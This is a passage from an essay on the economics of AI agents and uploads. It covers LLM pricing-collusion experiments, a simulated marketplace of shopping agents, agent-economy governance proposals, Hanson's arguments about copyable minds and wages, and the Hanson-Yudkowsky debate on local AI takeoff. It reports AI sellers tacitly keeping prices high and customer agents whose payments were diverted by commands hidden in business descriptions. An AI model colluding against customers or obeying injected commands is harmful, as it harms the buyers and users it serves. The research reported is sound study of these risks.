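Their ideas about law leaned further towards anarcho-capitalism. They argued that a democracy of programs would fail because any program could create voters. They preferred competing legal systems that programs could choose between, with treaties to settle disputes across systems, and referred readers to *The Machinery of Freedom* for similar ideas. That reference documents the influence, but little else in the design depends on these legal ideas. Encapsulation, auctions and rents would work just as well if a single company wrote the law for every program on its network. The design depends more on Hayek's point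 about dispersed knowledge, since without it a central scheduler might do the same job with less accounting.

### Sellers that avoid price wars

Economists have since run experiments close to the one Miller and Drexler suggested, using language models as the traders. In Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), two AI agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The agents could not communicate with each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

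Each unit cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92. The economists ran GPT-4 with two sets of instructions, 21 times each. When they mentioned to the model that lower prices sell more, prices averaged 1.69 in the last fifty rounds. When they instead repeated the importance of profit, prices were higher and total profits came close to the monopoly level. In a February 2026 rerun with the profit-focused instructions and a much more capable model, GPT-5.2, prices averaged 1.79.

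The agents' notes suggested a reason, since some mentioned a wish to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues tested this by returning to earlier points in the runs, replacing an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and letting it choose again. The agent then set a substantially higher price, which is good evidence that such plans affect what the agents do.

This exposes an ambiguity in *Comparative Ecology*. Miller and Drexler used repeated dealings to explain why a seller stays honest with a buyer. But sellers also meet one another repeatedly, and among sellers "cooperation" means keeping prices up. The agents tended to cut prices after a rival's cut and raise them after a rival's rise, with the response fading over several rounds. None of them stole anything or broke a property boundary. Being nice and retaliatory can sustain a cartel just as well as honest trade.

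Collusion should be harder with more firms. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a similar market and mixed models from different companies. Competition would have led to a price of 1.33 and monopoly to 2.05. Each firm had a strong incentive to undercut the others. If one dropped its price to 1.50 while the rest stayed at the monopoly price, it would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and cut each rival's profit to 0.08. Lee ran each combination twenty times, for 200 rounds each time. The table shows some results from the last fifty rounds, with profit scaled so that 0% is the competitive level and 100% the monopoly level.

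| Sellers | Average price | Extra profit captured | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The figure for GPT is negative because in most runs its sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, which hurt everyone, and not because the sellers competed. Similarly, in four of the Gemini runs, all the sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there. They earned less than half the competitive profit, while their notes described a stable cooperative equilibrium. Hayek thought of competition as a way of discovering facts, but these sellers stopped searching for better prices.

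Lee used each company's cheapest model with its reasoning set to the minimum, so the figures are weak evidence about the best models. The GPT-5.2 result is some evidence that capability alone does not remove the problem. Lee also cites a study by Assad and colleagues of simpler pricing software in a real market, German petrol stations. It found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did.

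Miller and Drexler could reply that none of these agents had survived a long competition for customers, and Lee's results give that reply some support. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most because it priced just below the models that kept prices high. If owners kept switching to whichever model earned the most, they might all end up with DeepSeek, and four DeepSeek sellers captured only 24% of the extra profit.

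But selection could also work the other way. When Fish and colleagues matched an agent with the profit-focused instructions against one told about undercutting, the undercutter earned more, but two profit-focused agents together earned more than two undercutters. A shopkeeper choosing software for one shop would prefer the undercutter, while a vendor supplying the whole trade would have reason to sell the profit-focused one.

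Further tests by Fish and colleagues suggest that auctions are vulnerable too. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid. Agents reminded that low bids mean higher profits kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value each, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that high bids win more often. This shows that a few words in the instructions can change how much of the value the auctioneer receives. It doesn't directly test Drexler and Miller's scheme, because they chose an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

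### Buyers that take the first offer

The pricing experiments used equations to represent customers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, used agents for both customers and businesses. Its simulated market had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent might have to find a restaurant that served certain dishes and had live music. It searched a directory, questioned the restaurants' agents, received offers and paid for one.

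The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the business met every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set the value at twice the average price of the items. If the items usually cost $10, a customer who got everything for $9 gained $11, and a customer who paid $9 at a restaurant without the music lost $9.

The better models found fairly good deals. Using an ordinary keyword search, they did better than a shopper who picked the cheapest suitable menu without asking about anything else. When the researchers gave them the three best matches to start from, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. This supports part of the 1988 argument, since by asking businesses, the agents learned facts that no central directory held.

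Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced the customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this was partly because agents running on every model they tested tended to accept the first offer they received. The agents did so between 60% and 100% of the time, and hardly ever chose the third offer. In such a market, a business gains more from answering quickly than from improving its food or lowering its price.

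Some businesses in the experiment also cheated by claiming false awards, inventing reviews, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants or hiding commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models did not. Hidden commands often diverted all of these models' payments to the cheating business.

*Markets and Computation* anticipated that programs would lie to each other. It relies on encapsulation to stop one program from tampering with another, and leaves each program to be sceptical of what others tell it. These defences were separate because a message could mislead a program but not rewrite it. Language models blur that distinction because they take in instructions and information through the same stream of text. For example, a restaurant's description can change what a customer's agent is trying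 to do without breaching encapsulation.

These were 2025 models, and the ones that best resisted manipulation were among the strongest, so newer models may be warier buyers. The market was also static. Customers' agents did not remember bad purchases or consult a reputation service, the mechanisms Miller and Drexler expected to drive out fraud. The preference for first offers is harder to dismiss, because the strongest models had it too.

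### Rules for present-day agent markets

If property rights do not stop AI agents from colluding, perhaps a further rule can. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the simplest one, an instruction not to collude, in markets where two AI firms chose how much to produce. Lee reports that the instruction did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. This result favours something like a competition authority, which the 1988 papers left out.

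In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a much longer set of rules. They use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. They ask whether people designed such an economy or it grew unplanned, and how permeable it is, meaning how easily trouble inside it could spread to the human economy. They expect a highly permeable one to emerge by accident unless somebody acts. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed suddenly, probably because automated traders were reacting to one another.

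The remedies Tomašev and colleagues propose differ from Miller and Drexler's 1988 design. Miller and Drexler wanted computational markets to be part of the human market, with real dollars and many currencies exchanging freely. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate currency for agents, with some human oversight where it converts into ordinary money, so that a crash might not spread to the human economy. They also propose verifiable credentials, registration and monitoring, whereas the earlier papers relied on reputation and let traders remain anonymous. Their proposed "mission economies" would direct agents' efforts towards public goals, a kind of good that Miller and Drexler admitted a market would undersupply.

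The largest addition by Tomašev and colleagues is a fairness rule adapted from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would get the same starting budget of agent currency, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power or access to data. The outcome would count as fair if nobody preferred another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Miller and Drexler had no such rule, and had less need of one because their traders were only programs, whereas agents that bargain for people bring their owners' inequalities into the market.

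Giving the agents equal budgets would not make them equally skilled. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and concede that such assistants might also bid better in the auction. People without an agent would need some other arrangement.

The proposal keeps much of the older economics. Tomašev and colleagues favour markets partly because people's preferences are too many and too complex for any single coordinator to handle, which is close to Hayek's argument. In one of their examples, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation and one pays the other to give way, much as Coase's farmer might pay the cattle-raiser. But they do not share the confidence that an order nobody designed will probably be good, and they want to prevent such an order from growing spontaneously.

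AI programs may already be starting to trade. Bansal and colleagues noted in 2025 that shopping agents could already navigate websites for customers, and that Google had launched protocols that let agents communicate and pay. An agent that pays from its user's accounts spends ordinary money, and its budget depends on what its owner can afford. A separate agent currency would work only if many companies and governments adopted it together. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single actor controls how permeable the agent market is to the wider economy.

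## Why did copyable minds seem to imply very low wages?

Miller and Drexler saw no harm in letting a program go bankrupt, because their programs were not people, but Robin Hanson considered programs that were people. Hanson (1990) argued in *Down and Out in Nanoland* that nanotechnology might leave most people "living near the edge of poverty". He was a NASA researcher at the time and posted the argument to an internet newsgroup on December 31.

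Nanotechnology mattered because he expected it to make uploads possible. Uploads can copy themselves cheaply, so those that want to can multiply faster than total wealth grows, and average wealth per copy falls. By "poor" he meant that a copy would have most of its capital tied up in the hardware it ran on. It would have to manage the rest carefully, since bankruptcy would mean erasure.

He thought investors would keep paying for copies because minds and machines are more productive together. A thousand or a million minds directing half a billion simple digging machines would mine an asteroid better than one mind directing a billion. Rich people who avoided copying themselves could still "live like kings", but their share of the economy would shrink.

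Hanson ended by asking readers where the argument went wrong. In his 2006 email debate with Hughes, he recalled that he was halfway through his first year of graduate economics at Christmas 1993. He had therefore reached his conclusion about wages before his graduate training in the subject.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson wrote *If Uploads Come First* during that Christmas holiday. It assumes that AI is hard to design, so computers become as powerful as a human brain before anyone can write software as intelligent as a person. Human minds are then still in demand, and the only way to manufacture one is to scan a brain.

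His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She will keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy will start from scratch. If she doesn't mind either way whether she has copies, she will agree as long as the copy can earn enough for a life worth living.

A lender can pay for a copy's hardware and recover the money from the copy's wages. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, the upload would find life worthwhile on $10,000 a year, and the loan costs $5,000 a year to repay. Another copy then makes sense to both her and the lender at any wage above $15,000. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage, so the copying continues until the wage falls to about $15,000. If another equally good uploaded lawyer would be content to live on $3,000, her copies will push the wage down to $8,000.

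Most uploads might refuse to be copied, but a few willing ones could fill the whole legal profession, because a copy needs no childhood or law school. Ordinary parents cannot expand the workforce nearly that fast. Hanson expected economic growth to outpace even the fastest human birth rates, such as those of the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. But the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories built hardware for them.

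Pay for copyable minds can fall no lower than a subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of keeping a worker running. The economist Bryan Caplan's review for Econlib shows that Hanson later linked his argument to Thomas Malthus, who wrote in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Caplan thought Malthus's model had failed for biological humans for centuries but would work for minds that people could copy like software.

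In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimated that almost all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once employers could choose among uploads of about a thousand people and knew about a thousand useful ways to adjust them. That range is wide, and in a review of the book, Bayesian Investor (2016) asked whether pay would end up 1% or 50% above subsistence. The reviewer thought Hanson hinted at the higher figure and worried that readers of short summaries would miss the difference.

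An upload earning only subsistence wages could still live comfortably in a virtual world, without hunger or illness. Rare talent would earn little extra. Today a firm hires fewer lawyers than it would if lawyers were as cheap as janitors. Once the best lawyer costs no more to copy than the best janitor, the two should earn about the same.

Copying also lets employers pay for less rest. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) describes a plumber who works two hours a day. Each morning an employer makes a thousand copies of him, each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor has the rest of the day off and remembers a life of leisure. The employer gets 2,000 hours of plumbing and pays for only 22 hours of free time.

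### Who gets copied

As wages fell, more and more uploads would come from capable people who "value life even when life is hard". Hanson expected lenders to look for such people, since a worker who needs little can repay more. If one lawyer in a thousand accepts low pay and only she makes copies, almost all lawyers will soon share her values, without anyone having changed their mind.

Hanson expected that, over many rounds of copying, selection would favour whichever values brought a family of copies the highest long-term return. Families that rarely copied themselves would fall behind, and those that copied recklessly would become numerous for a while and then lose ground too. Leisure would survive to the extent that it made workers more productive, but other comforts would tend to disappear. The desire to raise children would also tend to disappear, because an employer who needed a worker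 could copy an adult.

Attitudes to death might change as well. Suppose a job is likely to fail and leave the copy who takes it unable to pay for its hardware. Many people would refuse to create that copy. Others might see its death as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party, and Hanson expected selection to favour people with this second view.

### A model of growth

Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, told the Extropians list that he had finally done some formal analysis and that it confirmed "simple intuitions". He produced a fuller version in 2001. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adapts the standard textbook model of economic growth to any machine that can replace a human worker, whether it is an upload or an AI. Output is

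Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including people's training. This form is called Cobb–Douglas. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson set α at 0.25, so 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%. He set β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. The three add up to 0.77, which means that doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. He chose such diminishing returns to keep his estimates conservative.

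Competing employers pay each worker the marginal product of labour, which is the output that one more worker would add. In this model it equals αY/L, where Y is output, L is the number of workers and α is labour's fixed share of output. So as long as all workers are human, wages rise whenever output grows faster than the population.

Once computers become cheap enough, an investor can use hardware either as an ordinary computer or to run a machine mind as a worker. If running workers earns more, investors will add workers until both uses earn the same. From then on, wages fall as fast as the price of computers.

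The same reasoning gives the growth rate. Writing g for the yearly growth rate of each quantity, the production formula implies

gY = gA + αgL + βgK + γgM.

If interest rates stay constant, investors add to general capital as fast as output grows, so gK = gY. They add computers faster than that, because computers keep getting cheaper, so gM = gY − gP, where gP is the growth rate of computer prices and is negative. Without machine minds, labour grows at the rate of the human population, gH. With them, factories can produce labour as they produce computers, so gL = gY − gP. Substituting these into the formula and solving for gY gives, in both cases,

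gY = (gA + α̃gH − γ̃gP) / (1 − β − γ̃).

α̃ is the exponent on work that only humans can do, and γ̃ is the exponent on everything that computers can do. Without machine minds, α̃ is 0.25 and γ̃ is 0.02. When machines can do every job, α̃ falls to 0 and γ̃ rises to 0.27.

Hanson assumed that population grows by 1.5% a year and technology by 1%, and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7% a year. Without machine minds, growth is

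(0.010 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 0.0207 / 0.48 = 4.3% a year.

With them, it is

(0.010 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.104 / 0.23 = 45% a year.

Growth is faster partly because the rapid improvement in computers now applies to labour too, which makes the top of the fraction five times as large. The bottom also falls by about half, because a growing economy can now spend its extra output on adding workers as well as machines.

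Hanson also considered a world in which some jobs remain exclusively human, perhaps because customers see status in having a real person serve them. He lowered α̃ to 0.05 instead of zero, which leaves 0.22 for computers. The table compares the three cases, and its last column is calculated from his formulas.

| Case | α̃ | γ̃ | Growth per year | Output doubles in | Human wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
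| No machine minds | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years | Rise 2.8% a year |
| Machines can do every job | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months | Halve every two years |
| Some jobs only for humans | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months | Rise about 30% a year after an initial drop |

If a few jobs still require humans, growth is somewhat slower, but human wages eventually rise instead of falling. At the changeover, people's share of output falls to a fifth of what it was, so a sudden change would also cut their pay to a fifth. Their pay would then grow quickly enough to recover in five or six years. Machine workers' pay would still fall with computer prices. The case for low pay is therefore much stronger for copies than for people, whose pay depends on what the owners of capital want to buy.

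The exact share going to human-only jobs also depends on the Cobb–Douglas form, which holds it at 5% however cheap everything else becomes. Aghion, Jones and Jones use the economist William Baumol's work on "cost disease" to argue that things that are essential but hard to improve may limit growth. If customers cannot easily substitute other things for human work, the share of spending that goes to human work rises as other goods get cheaper. Growth would then be slower than Hanson's 31%, and people would do better relative to the machines.

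The growth figures are also sensitive to the exponents. Hanson found that raising all three by a fifth cut the doubling time with machine minds from 18 months to less than six months. In another version, where technology improves with production experience, lowering α̃ from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. These results support the claim that copyable labour speeds up growth, but give little indication of how much. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson preferred an estimated doubling time of a few weeks, based on how long factories take to produce their own mass in goods and on the historical trend in growth rates.

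In another version, machines take over jobs one type at a time, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. Each job makes the others more valuable, so cheap computers raise the pay of everyone they have not yet replaced. Wages could rise for a long time before falling, and might never fall if people's advantage grew without limit in the last few jobs. Rising wages early in automation are therefore not evidence for or against Hanson's forecast.

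### How people without jobs could get richer

In the second case in the table, output grows about ninetyfold in ten years while pay falls to 1/32 of its starting level. Both can happen because the number of workers doubles about every ten months. According to Hanson, the rest of the output goes to the owners of capital.

If people keep a fixed share of all capital, their income grows with the economy. A $10,000 holding that kept its share would be worth about $900,000 after ten years. In 1994 Hanson told ordinary readers that they could "stop working, yet get richer and richer". He advised them to prepare by holding property and mutual funds, and suggested that markets might let them sell part of their future wages to buy such assets. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he said that all humans would have to retire but would collectively be rich.

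A person who owns nothing gets no share of this collective growth. Hanson claimed in 1994 that uploads make it *possible* to leave almost everyone better off. Economists often argue similarly that the winners from free trade gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Hanson conceded that many people might fail to diversify and then demand that politicians fix their mistake. In the 2006 debate, James Hughes, the critic of Extropian politics, asked him to consider the billions of people who live on a few dollars a day. Hughes wondered whether Hanson meant to distribute fund shares to everyone, which Hughes would have welcomed.

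The whole calculation also supposes that uploads and AIs would go on respecting people's titles to shares and land, which is a separate question.

### Taking the premises away

Most of these premises are textbook economics. Cobb–Douglas production, marginal-product wages and investors who seek the best return belong to no political school, and Malthus wrote long before the Austrian school existed. Three other premises are closer to laissez-faire: uploads are allowed to copy themselves without limit, lenders can collect their debts, and no government effectively prevents the outcome.

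Hanson's results depend most on the assumption that minds can be copied without restriction. If a law let the combined number of machine minds and people grow by only 1.5% a year, labour would be as scarce as it is today, growth would return to 4.3%, and wages would again rise with output per worker. This would eliminate both the boom and the poverty that Hanson predicted, so a cap on copying could not prevent the poverty while keeping the boom. Hanson drew the same conclusion in the debate, writing that the only way to raise upload wages far above the cost of making uploads would be to prevent most uploads from existing.

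Enforceable debts matter less to wages than they seem to. If uploads could escape their debts, lenders would stop funding copies, but an owner could still buy hardware and keep the copy's earnings, or an upload could give its copies the money they needed. Hanson said in 2012 that most of his predictions hold whether a copy starts with a loan, with a gift or as a slave. When a member of the Extropians list objected in October 1998 that the growth model assumed slavery, Hanson replied that it did not, and that slavery would not affect the results.

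The debts matter more to the people who are supposed to live on capital, because in 1994 Hanson expected much of their gain to come from loan repayments by uploads. He suggested that lenders could refuse to lend to an upload if another copy in its family had deliberately defaulted, or could lend to the whole family at once, and noted that the law would have to allow this. If uploads could default freely, their pay might still be low, but outsiders would receive less of what the uploads produced.

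The last premise is that politics does not change the outcome, although Hanson did discuss politics in 1994. He thought that if voters forced politicians to act, the politicians should "tax uploads and copies, rather than forbidding them" and give the money to people who would otherwise lose. Total wealth would then grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than without uploads.

In the example of the contract lawyer, if such a tax takes $5,000 a year from each copy, copying stops when the wage reaches $20,000 instead of $15,000. Clients pay more and there are fewer copies, but each copy still takes home $15,000 to cover its living costs and its loan, so the tax doesn't raise an upload's standard of living. The revenue could support a human lawyer who has lost her job, so the claim that people without capital must become destitute holds only if there is no such tax.

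Hanson remarked in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would be a tax on the poor for the benefit of the relatively rich. He returned to the point in *Em Redistribution*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. If a government applied ordinary income-based redistribution to everyone, money would flow from humans to uploads, because a typical upload would earn less than the poorest human. He added that such a system might allow for uploads' lower living costs, but might then press people who needed aid to become uploads themselves. When asked who should pay whom, Hughes had answered "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you". However, a million copies of one lawyer are rich as a family even though each is poor, and Hughes admitted that he had no settled answer to that.

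### Could anyone enforce a limit?

In addition to a tax, Hughes wanted limits on copying and on working hours, and laws requiring uploads to spend at least 30% of their computing time on themselves. He agreed that such rules would reduce the incentive to make uploads, and compared them to child labour laws, which also gave some parents less reason to have children.

Hanson replied with an example in which running an upload costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. An upload wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Legal employees would cost him $1 million a year, while 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers. His copies would not report him. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer capable of running an upload efficiently. They would also have to close any "free wage zone" abroad, which Hanson thought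 would take global governance, and Hughes agreed.

Hanson and Hughes still disagreed about how hard enforcement would be. Hanson guessed that regulation could raise pay by no more than about ten times, perhaps from $1 a year to $10. Hughes expected cheaper surveillance to make strict enforcement affordable, as cameras do for speed limits. *The Age of Em* gives Hughes some support, since it predicts that most uploads will live in a few large, dense cities. Inspectors would know where to look, and workers hidden far away could not easily hold meetings with fast uploads in the city. But if those cities compete for business, some may choose not to inspect. Bostrom, who discussed Hanson's scenario at length, concluded that a singleton might be needed to control such competition.

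Hughes and Hanson also disagreed about whether Hanson had taken laissez-faire for granted. Hughes thought Hanson shared the free-market outlook of many American economists and most transhumanists of the 1990s. Hanson denied being a libertarian. He said that economists usually begin with a lightly regulated case because it is simplest, then add regulations to see what changes. He had already called this "the first analytical step" in a 1998 reply to the Extropians list.

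Other assumptions were possible. Hughes pointed out that Hans Moravec, who had commented on a draft of *If Uploads Come First*, later proposed extending Social Security to everyone who lost their job to robots. Hanson had considered a tax and given reasons to doubt that bans would hold, but he covered these alternatives in a few paragraphs and the unregulated case in detail. *The Age of Em* also goes beyond a baseline. In a passage that Caplan quotes, Hanson says the book assumes that "our social systems will mostly fail" to prevent outcomes many people would regret. This is a forecast about governments, and the growth model does not support it.

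Hanson also had a moral reason for opposing strict limits. He told Hughes that creating a creature whose life is worth living is good, so there would be a strong moral objection to any policy that raised uploads' pay by preventing vast numbers of them from existing. Hughes held that only existing people have rights. Hanson's moral view doesn't depend on support for free markets, since a socialist could accept it and a libertarian could reject it.

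Free-market ideas influenced other parts of *The Age of Em* more clearly than the wage argument. Hanson expects competition to spread more efficient institutions, including prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He had promoted these markets for years. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander called the assumption that competition leads to optimal institutions dangerous, and compared it to a prediction from 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q as inefficient. The wage argument does not need this assumption, because employers only have to notice that a copy is cheaper, which is much easier than discovering the best way to run a government.

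### Could the copies hold out for more?

If every good contract lawyer is a copy of one woman, the copies might agree not to undercut each other. Hanson himself raised this possibility in 1994. He compared uploads to software, which sells for far more than the cost of another copy because the seller has to recover the cost of development. He suggested that some families of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make, to control prices.

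A commenter on Overcoming Bias doubted that contracts within a family of copies could prevent undercutting, since "no contract magically enforces itself". A copy facing deletion would work for a cent less than the others. But the loans that pay for copies need enforcement too. A legal system that enforced every voluntary contract would enforce both a family's agreement to keep its price up and its promise to repay a bank. If wages are low only because courts enforce the loan but not the price agreement, they depend on competition law as well as on free markets.

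Hanson relied instead on competition between families of copies. His 1994 argument requires enough willing uploads that they cannot "effectively conspire to keep their wages high". If the best family of lawyers is 20% more productive than the next, it can charge about 20% more before clients switch. With hundreds of families close to the top of each profession, the premium should be small. This is presumably why *The Age of Em* predicts near-subsistence pay only after about a thousand scans.

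The reply is good but not conclusive. In the pricing experiments described earlier, AI sellers from rival firms kept prices well above the competitive level without any agreement, although mixing several kinds of seller usually made this harder. Uploads who knew one another's families well might hold their wages up in the same way. This would be difficult in any job an outsider could learn, because a lender could pay to train a newcomer and then copy them. Collusion therefore seems more likely to keep pay somewhat above subsistence than to restore anything like today's wages.

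### Would values have to drift?

Joe Jenkins, the list member who had asked about slavery, also doubted that minds would tolerate seeing thousands of copies of themselves. He wondered whether a wave of suicides might stop the process, but recognised that employers need only one willing participant. People already differ greatly in how much they want to work, and Hanson thought this variation was probably enough without drugs or more brutal ways of changing minds. The low-wage result therefore requires a few people with unusual values at the start, but no later change in anyone's values.

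Hughes argued that a society, rather than employers, could choose which traits to encourage. That is possible, but it requires a different rule from the one that protects wages. A cap on the total number of uploads raises pay, but employers might still fill it with copies of the same few workaholics. Hanson observed that preventing selection would also require a strict limit on how many copies any one person could have. If a law only limited each living person to a hundred copies, no small group could take over the population, but hundreds of billions of uploads could still compete for work.

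Caplan accepted the selection argument but thought Hanson had not taken it far enough. In Econlib (2016), he asked why employers would not choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any private life. *The Age of Em* often argues that uploads will behave like people because they are copies of people. Caplan argued that if employers copied only a tiny and very unusual group, most of the book's detail about uploads' lives would be roughly the opposite of the truth. The prediction of very low wages would be even more secure, since such workers would ask for even less.

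## Would one project outgrow the world economy?

Hanson's forecast of low wages depends on competition between many families of uploads and many lenders. After a local takeoff, the winning project could set its own terms, and the forecast would no longer apply. Hanson thought such a takeoff very unlikely, for economic reasons. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* lists a 1994 exchange in *Extropy* in which he doubted that nanotechnology would arrive as suddenly as Eric Drexler feared.

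### The charge of autarky

Hanson gave his main argument in *Dreams of Autarky* (2001), which he first posted to the Extropians list in September 1999. Autarky is self-sufficiency. Small tribes once made almost everything they used, but over the last few centuries towns, regions and countries have specialised and traded. Hanson thought the benefits far exceeded the cost of moving goods around the world, because specialists who work near one another get much better at improving what they do. He believed this division of labour had made people rich, and that futurists kept forgetting it.

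His examples included space colonies that import almost no material from Earth, nanotechnology factories that turn a few chemicals into any product, and programs with human common sense. He also included the "local singularity", his name for a local takeoff.

Hanson argued that a local singularity needs a very unusual technology. A small group must be able to keep advancing it without relying on advances made elsewhere, and those advances alone must be enough to let the group take over the world. He knew of no such technology. Computer chips don't qualify, because each reduction in size is harder than the last, and progress continues because a richer world can spend more on the problem.

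Hanson also pointed out that when regions were isolated, the smaller ones grew more slowly. This is good evidence that connection helps groups of people with similar abilities, but weaker evidence about a group whose machines think far better than anyone else's, because no isolated region ever had that advantage. He suggested that people picture the future as a self-sufficient tribe because their ancestors lived in one. Even if he is right, that would not show that any particular scenario is wrong.

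Hanson raised the same objection to private law, which Bell and David Friedman had defended. He argued that people's dealings overlap, so two people may want a say in the treaties other people's legal services make. If everyone has a say in everyone's law, he wrote, "private law is no more". He also thought it reasonable to fear that legal services would divide up territory and exploit it, as private protection agencies had often done.

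In 2001 Hanson added "crypto credentials", which use encryption to give a person a separate identity for each relationship. A job applicant might prove that she went to a good school without revealing anything else. But Hanson expected that employers would ask for more, and that small leaks would let others connect the identities.

These passages make it hard to read the essay as Extropian politics applied to AI. Economists of every school have written about the division of labour since Adam Smith, and Hanson readily used it to argue against both the institutions and the technologies the group favoured.

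Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist on the list, joined the discussion eight days after the first version appeared. He expected that a sudden takeover would take at least a small country or a major corporation, unless AI could already do part of the design work. His message's signature included the words "Voting for Libertarians", so a general distrust of markets probably doesn't explain his later belief in local takeoff.

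### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued this question at length in blog posts in late 2008, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

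Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that help make better tools and keeps the main improvements to itself. It plans to continue until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart understood very early how computer tools could help improve one another, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

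Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the minds of the people who used them. He compared the tools to an optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, being run on itself. Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, and that extra speed leads to a further gain one fifth as large, and so on. The total is 20% + 4% + 0.8% + …, which never exceeds 25%. If each gain instead led to a larger one, improvement would run away, as a nuclear chain reaction does when each neutron releases more than one other. Engelbart's tools might have had that effect if every click of the mouse had raised his IQ by one point.

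### The argument from past growth

Hanson also argued from economic history. *Dreams of Autarky* gives figures for how often the world economy doubled: about every 200,000 years before farming, every 1,000 years before industry, and every 15 years in the last century. Growth therefore sped up about 200-fold and then 67-fold. A third speed-up of similar size would cut the doubling time to between four and twelve weeks. Hanson's estimate in 2008 was a week to a month. He put the chance that the pattern would fail at between a quarter and a half.

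He therefore expected very fast growth, but did not expect one group to keep the gains. His 2001 growth model likewise treated the world as a single economy. In a post on what lets winners pull ahead, he noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form, whereas farming and industry left much smaller gaps between competitors. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily, which let people copy what worked.

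The same post lists antitrust action among the things that can stop one competitor from winning too much, and legal barriers among those that can keep rivals from sharing information. By this reasoning, strictly enforcing trade secrets would make a local takeoff more likely, and having a competition authority would make it less likely. The argument against a local takeoff depends on ideas spreading, and a planned economy that shared its research openly would meet that condition just as well as a free market would.

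Hanson gave a less reassuring history in another post, where he wrote that the few places that adopted a new way of life "won so big that others were eventually converted or displaced". Two or three transitions are also a small sample for predicting who will share in the next one.

Yudkowsky objected that the whole record came from people with the same kind of brain. He asked whether computing power would have grown at the same pace over the past fifty years if the researchers had been running on the latest chips. If not, a trend measured in calendar years is a poor guide to a time when AIs do the research. Hanson had already argued from history against Yudkowsky's view that changes in the process of thinking matter more than any other innovation. If that were so, Hanson argued, the arrival of humans should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, yet the jumps seem to have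 been similar in size.

### Swallowing the supply chain

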